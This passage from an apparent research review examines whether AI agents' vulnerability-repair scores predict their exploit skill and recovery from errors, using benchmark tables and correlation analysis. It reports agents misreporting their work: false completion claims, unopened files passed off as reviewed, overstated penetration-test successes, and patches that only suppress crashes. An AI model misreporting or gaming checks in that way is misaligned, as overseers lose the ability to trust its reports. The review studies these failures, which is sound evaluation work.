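An agent's admission of failure is much more trustworthy than its claim of success, because agents that misreport their results mostly overstate them. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

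Agents sometimes claim to have done work that they never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files.

Other false claims probably come from misunderstanding the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 14.7% of agents' claims about how a fix would work were wrong, compared with 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. An agent that misunderstands its own fix may also choose a test that cannot expose the mistake.

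The clearest similarity between repair and attack may be that agents overstate their success at both. Auditors rejected 48% of the successes that agents claimed in simulated penetration tests, even though a successful attack is supposed to be its own proof. But none of these studies tested whether the models that overstate their repairs most also overstate their attacks most.

### Review and renewed attack

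If agents overrate their repairs, asking them to review their work might help. Heldt and colleagues compared structured self-review instructions with a generic request to review, using GPT-6 Sol. In eight of nine matched pairs, the two repairs had equal scores, and in six of those eight both scored zero. In the ninth pair, the repair scored 0.833 with the structured instructions and 0 with the generic request, which accounts for the entire average gain of 0.093.

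The experiment cannot show whether review helps at all, because every repair run was supposed to include some form of it. The researchers also confirmed delivery of the review instructions in only ten of the 30 runs. One run does show that an agent can notice an error without recovering from it. During its structured review, the agent withdrew its earlier conclusion that the program had no vulnerability, but the patch it then wrote scored zero.

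Another experiment tested whether repairs withstood further attacks. In 524 intervals between software changes, tests had confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of those intervals (18%). Some of these intervals covered unfinished work rather than submitted repairs, but they show that a program can easily pass a single test and still be vulnerable.

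Heldt and colleagues also had attacking and defending agents take turns on the same software. In the 117 rounds where the defender moved first and changed the code, the attacker won 115. These wins don't show how often attackers recovered after a repair, because the attacker also won whenever the defender's patch failed to build or broke the program. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, the attacker did recover. The patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and later succeeded.

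### One model in two harnesses

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested eight older agents on 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Whether attacking or repairing, the agent received a description of the vulnerability and up to three attempts. A patch succeeded if the supplied exploit no longer worked and the program still passed its health checks. Three agents ran in commercial coding harnesses, and five ran in a simple command-line harness based on the one from Cybench.

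| Model | Harness | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3 | Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o4-mini | Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Command line | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Command line | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Command line | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| o3 | Command line | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Command line | 37.5% | 50.0% |

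When run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 35% in the command-line harness, while its exploit score differed by 10 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also patched more vulnerabilities in a coding harness but exploited fewer, although it used extended reasoning only in the command-line harness. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered exploit scores in Codex CLI, where o3 refused 14.1% of the time and o4-mini 11.2%. In the command-line harness, o3 refused 0.37% of the time.

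The rank correlation between exploit and patch scores, calculated as before, is 0.13 for all eight agents and 0.71 for the five in the command-line harness. Five agents are too few to establish a relationship, but the contrast suggests a reason for the low correlation in Heldt and colleagues' data, which also mixed harnesses. Models that are better at repair may tend to be better at attack too, with differences between harnesses obscuring the pattern. If a repair score from a coding product has any value for predicting attacks, much of that value would be lost when the attacks are run in another harness.

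### How the repair check changes the result

On BountyBench, coding agents look much better at defence than offence, but the gap depends on what counts as a repair. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded the same patches in several ways. The weakest check tested only whether the original crashing input still caused a crash. Stricter checks added related crashing inputs, then compared the patched program's behaviour on harmless inputs with a correctly repaired version's.

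| Agent | Original input stopped | Related inputs also stopped | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

The weak check inflated scores by a factor of 1.83 on average across 11 agents. It also changed their ranking. GPT-5 scored 18 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the original input but slightly lower when every check counted. Many patches suppressed the crash where it appeared instead of fixing its cause, a security form of the overfitting researchers had found in GenProg's patches.

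Memorisation is a problem here too. On an older benchmark, *SEC-bench*, Shen and colleagues estimated that 25% of agents' patches were close enough to the developers' published fixes to suggest memorisation. When *SEC-bench* appeared in 2025, the best agents patched 34.0% of its vulnerabilities and produced a working crash input for 18.0%. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the patching tasks. Some of that rise reflects better models, but counting memorised or superficial patches as successes exaggerates it.

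In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), defenders' apparent lead over attackers disappeared under stricter definitions of success. Two teams of agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own while attacking the other team's. Over 23 matches, 54.3% of the 46 team entries patched at least one vulnerability, while 28.3% broke into the opponent's machine. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the machine's services fully available, and to 15.2% when they also had to keep the opponent out. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

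Defending agents often lost availability by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability. A repair benchmark that tests only the patched function would not detect such damage. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results do not measure fully autonomous performance. The experiment also used only one model, so it can't show whether models that defend better also attack better. In the published match results, 8 of the 13 entries that broke in also patched their own machine, as did 17 of the 33 that did not break in. That difference could easily be due to chance.

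Scores also depend on how much help the agent gets. EVMbench tests agents on flaws in smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the vulnerabilities and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. This reverses the BountyBench pattern. However, the exploit tasks covered only a selected subset, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) argues that the patching tasks were hard largely because agents had to find the flaws first. A low patching score may therefore reflect poor detection rather than poor repair.

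*CWE-bench* also requires agents to find the flaws themselves, in 250 tasks based on real projects. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.1% on single attempts, followed closely by three other models. Pass@4 is 79.2% for Opus 5.5 and 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but the extra successes come from starting over rather than recovering from errors.

### Attackers and reviewers

In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents from six models planted vulnerabilities in changes to open-source software. Agents from three models then reviewed the changes and repaired any flaw they found. A grader ran the attacker's exploit on the reviewed code to see whether it still worked. All three reviewers faced the same 1,088 valid attacks, so differences in their scores do not come from different flaws.

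| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Missed by approving the change | Missed by repairing the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 81% of misses | 19% of misses |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 83% of misses | 17% of misses |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91% | 21% of misses | 79% of misses |

The same three models also acted as attackers, and their exploits survived review in 7 to 9% of attempts. GPT-6 Sol was the best reviewer but not clearly a better attacker. Three models with such similar attack success rates are too few to show whether the two skills are related. Refusals again complicate the comparison, because Sonnet 5 refused 22% of its attack attempts and still succeeded about as often as GPT-6 Sol, which almost never refused.

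The misses are more informative about recovery than the catch rates of 88% and 91%, which don't show how the models failed. When a Claude reviewer missed an attack, it usually approved the code, so it had either not noticed the error or judged it harmless. When GPT-6 Sol missed one, it usually rejected the change but then edited the wrong place, so it had suspected an error but misdiagnosed it. During a long operation, a model that doesn't notice its errors would continue from a false assumption, while one that misdiagnoses them would waste time on useless fixes.

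The catch rates may also be too high. Yang, Lee and colleagues did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a reviewer could stop an exploit by removing a useful function. They also did not measure how often reviewers rejected harmless changes.

### Why neither score is a recovery rate

The paired experiments give some support for a skill shared by attack and repair. GPT-5.5 was the best of three systems at both on the 209 known flaws, and attack and repair ranks agreed fairly well among BountyBench's five agents in a single harness. But Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max were good at attacking flaws that they often could not repair. A repair score from one harness is therefore a poor basis for predicting attack success in another, even when the flaws are the same.

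Neither attack scores nor repair scores measure recovery, so predicting it is a different problem. On the known flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 96% in attack and 85% in repair. Like any final scores, these set only upper limits on the share of runs in which it recovered from an error and went on to succeed.

Attack and repair scores are only weakly related, but repair scores could still be more closely related to recovery. An agent that handles its own errors well may fail an attack because it refuses or lacks knowledge of the target. Conversely, attack and repair scores could correlate strongly because some models rarely make errors in either role. The paired studies report only isolated examples of recovery, which are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

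## Do the rankings agree? The same models across repair and attack benchmarks

Attack and repair scores have a rank correlation of about 0.05 across Heldt and colleagues' seven systems. This is surprisingly low, because even seemingly unrelated benchmarks usually rank models in a similar order. We need to know how well any two benchmarks agree before we can interpret a correlation between repair and attack scores.

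Epoch AI measured this with the scores in its public database. It kept only benchmarks that all shared at least five models with one another, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. The median was 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Pairs in the same category had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. (Epoch AI's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage reverses the last two figures.)

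The typical correlation is therefore only 0.11 higher when two benchmarks test the same kind of skill. Epoch AI had no separate category for cyber benchmarks, but a correlation of 0.7 between repair and attack scores would be unremarkable by this standard.

### Old models and new ones

Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend heavily on which models a benchmark covers. One of its benchmarks, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank GPT-2 XL below Opus 4.5, so benchmarks that cover such a wide range of models tend to produce similar rankings. The rankings can differ more when benchmarks cover only recent models.

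An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are nine models in three generations of three. Each generation beats the previous one at both repair and attack, but within each generation the best model at repair is the worst at attack. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

In each generation, two models have ranks that differ by 2 and one has the same rank on both tests, so each generation adds 8 to the sum of squared rank differences. The total is 24, and the correlation is 1 − 144/720, or 0.8. Despite this high correlation, an evaluator who used repair scores to rank the newest three models by attack ability would reverse their order.

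Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release dates. He fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks over time, then correlated how far models scored above or below those lines. Across 19 models, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so models that score above the trend on one benchmark still tend to do so on others. Some effect of time probably remains in the 0.71 because progress is not perfectly linear. None of the five benchmarks tests offensive skills.

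### One general factor, and perhaps a second

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how many separate abilities are needed to explain differences between models. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

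The first component, which Epoch AI interprets as general capability, captured about half the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that answers science questions well is therefore likely to be good at program repair too. But Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

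The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights for office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". If this component is real, part of a correlation between repair and attack scores could reflect developers' priorities. A company that trains its models mainly for long tasks with tools might raise both scores, even if neither skill helps with the other.

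Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but repair scores are a safer basis for predicting recovery in the deep one, because in the contingent world a developer could improve either one without the other. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world.

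Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from the scores on his five benchmarks, the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. This is weaker evidence of trade-offs between skills than it seems, because removing the component itself tends to produce negative correlations. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on some benchmarks must be below average on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on all five, the average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models' abilities.

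His comparison of older and newer models is more relevant. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a decline, and some of the benchmarks were close to saturation by then. Still, an average over many years may overstate how well benchmarks agree about current models.

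### What general ability alone would produce

Suppose that repair scores and attack scores each have a correlation of 0.85 with general capability and nothing else in common. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between repair and attack is

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225

or about 0.72, almost the same as Epoch AI's median for all pairs of benchmarks. An evaluator who found this correlation could easily mistake it for evidence that repair skill carries over to attacks.

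A partial correlation measures how strongly two scores are related after accounting for a third. If x is the repair score, y the attack score and g general capability, then

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²) × (1 − r_yg²))

where r_xy is the correlation between x and y, and so on. In the example, the numerator is 0.7225 − 0.7225, so the partial correlation is zero. Once we know a model's general capability, its repair score says nothing more about its attack score. If the correlation between repair and attack had been 0.80, the partial correlation would be (0.80 − 0.7225) / 0.2775, or about 0.28, which would suggest a modest link of their own.

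An observed partial correlation of 0.28 is statistically significant at the 5% level only with at least about 50 models, and a study would need about 100 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of that size. Very few models have published scores on the same repair benchmark and the same offensive one.

The measure of general capability also has to be very accurate. Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.9 with true general capability. Its correlation with each of the two scores is then 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, and the partial correlation is 0.33 instead of zero. An imperfect index can therefore produce an apparent special link stronger than the real one in the previous example.

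The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, is the obvious index to use, but it correlates with repair scores partly because it includes SWE-bench Verified. Controlling for the index could therefore hide a real link between repair and attack scores. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models.

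If repair and attack scores have a link of their own, it probably comes from something more general than shared subject matter, such as skill at diagnosing faults. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) mapped the concepts that SWE-bench covers and found computer security among the least represented. None of the benchmark's 12 projects is a security project.

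### Scores for the same models

The table below lists published scores on repair and offensive benchmarks. The repair scores come from two Anthropic *System Cards* (2026), one for Claude Opus 5 and one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic takes its figures for OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from public leaderboards.

Most scores in the first CyScenarioBench column come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which collected them from developers. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The last column shows Anthropic's later results on nine of the scenarios. A dash means these sources give no score.

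| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | CyScenarioBench | CyScenarioBench, nine scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 95.5% | – | 36.7% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 96.0% | – | – | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 29.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 88.6% | 74.4% | 16.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | – | 87.2% | 28% | – |
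| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | – | 94.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 0% | – |
| Muse Spark | – | – | – | 0% | – |

Whether the rankings in this table agree depends on which models and benchmarks are compared. Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and CyScenarioBench, a rank correlation of 1. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 rank in opposite orders on SWE-bench Pro and Cybench, a rank correlation of −1. With three models, each of these results has a one-in-six chance of occurring by luck. The table has too few points to fit a trend.

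The test conditions also differ. Mythos Preview's Cybench score comes from Anthropic, while the other three come from *Beyond Success Rate*, which limited each run to $2.10. Opus 4.8 gained much more than GPT-5.5 as the budget rose towards that limit, so the reversed order may reflect the models' running costs. A higher budget would help only to a limited extent, because Cybench is saturated.

Anthropic ran its own models at the highest reasoning effort and averaged five attempts per task for their repair scores, but it did not run the OpenAI models under the same conditions. Opus 4.8 leads Sol by 4.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, but changing the harness moved another model's score by 12 points in CAIS's tests of the same benchmark.

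The ranking also depends on which repair benchmark is used. Mythos 5 is slightly ahead of Opus 5 on SWE-bench Pro and slightly behind on SWE-bench Verified, where the half-point gap is two or three tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 16% of the Verified tasks have serious flaws. A model that passes 96% must have passed many of the flawed tasks, so small differences between top scores are weak evidence of a difference in repair skill.

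On CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% in one set of results and 24.4% in the other, so it trails Sol by either about 11 points or about 4. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores in its collection are comparable between developers, but that does not make them comparable with Anthropic's results, which use nine scenarios. Each scenario is therefore worth about 11 points. Irregular has also changed the set over time. It first tested Sol on 11 scenarios, then on 10 when it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, though Sol's score only moved from 28% to 27%.

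Two other benchmarks also show that such conditions can strongly affect results. *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests how well agents find vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, found that harness and reasoning effort make "uncontrolled model rankings difficult to interpret". Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that pairing a model with the right harness improved results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. The models they tested answered about 70% of security questions correctly but succeeded in only 20 to 40% of these contests, so a model's scores can differ greatly even between two cybersecurity tests.

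### Two models that are equally good at repair

Comparing one developer's models on tests that the developer ran avoids some of these problems. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for the offensive tests below. In the Firefox test, the model has to turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
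| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on both repair and attack benchmarks. Anthropic says that Opus 5 had no specific cyber training and that its offensive skill probably reflects general improvement. This supports the deep explanation, in which progress on ordinary tasks carries over to attacks. But the repair score rose by only 10 points, while the number of complete Firefox exploits rose sixfold.

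Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, but Mythos 5 completed 69% more Firefox exploits. Either exploitation is partly a separate skill, or Mythos 5 is also better at repair but both models score too close to the benchmark's ceiling for the difference to show. In both cases, an evaluator could not have predicted the gap in exploitation from the repair scores.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally good at finding vulnerabilities, at least in Anthropic's test on open-source programs, which gives them no clues about where to look. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80.0%, but Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 4. Repair scores may therefore be a better guide to finding flaws than to exploiting them. A plausible reason is that both repair and discovery require an agent to work out what is wrong with a program.

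AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 to be similar to Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges, which test whole operations. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. On Doing Life, a similar range with basic security measures, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than Mythos 5, but completed fewer steps on average. On Cooling Tower, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. The models' nearly equal repair scores therefore predicted their performance on the ranges better than the exploit tests did.

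That is encouraging for predicting recovery, because long operations depend on recovery more than single exploits do. But the comparison covers only two models, and Mythos 5 did clearly better on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations.

Models with similar scores on general coding tasks can score very differently on attack tasks. On FrontierBench, a newer and harder version of Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% in Anthropic's tests. On the nine CyScenarioBench scenarios, Sonnet 5 scored 3.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 24.4%. FrontierBench requires an agent to do long command-line tasks and deal with whatever goes wrong, although it is not a repair benchmark because it includes science and engineering tasks as well as programming.

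### A jump ahead of the trend

An evaluator might also use repair scores to predict when models will reach a given level of offensive skill. This works only if the two improve at a steady pace relative to each other. Epoch AI's cyber index shows that offensive skill can suddenly rise above its past trend.

The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

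score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit the published scores, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. When Epoch AI assessed Mythos Preview in June 2026, its index used about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which tested exploitation.

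Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to large gains on two exploitation benchmarks (AISI's ranges and a test on smart contracts). It saw less evidence of a large gain in finding vulnerabilities, because the surge in discoveries after the release coincided with much higher spending on searching for them.

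Repair scores jumped at about the same time. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 6 points to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93.9%. An evaluator who saw this result before running any cyber tests would have had a good reason to run them. But the jump came with the model, so it gave no earlier warning, and a repair score of 93.9% does not indicate a seven-month lead in exploitation. Some of the rise may also come from flawed or memorized tasks.

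Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales its indices for software engineering, mathematics and cyber to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can therefore show a sudden jump in one domain, but not whether cyber skills improve faster than repair skills over the long term.

### Recovery itself

No published study seems to correlate repair scores with recovery in offensive runs. The scores in the tables above can't show whether the two are correlated, because they all measure final outcomes. Irregular reported that Sol's performance declined when tasks required it to stay coherent for a long time or make quick decisions, but gave no recovery rate.

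The studies that count recoveries cover desktop, web, command-line and tool-use tasks. In the closest offensive equivalent, an audit, Yu and colleagues tested only two models and labelled errors only in failed runs. Even if they had measured recovery rates across all runs, comparing two models could only give a rank correlation of 1 or −1, or none if the models tied.
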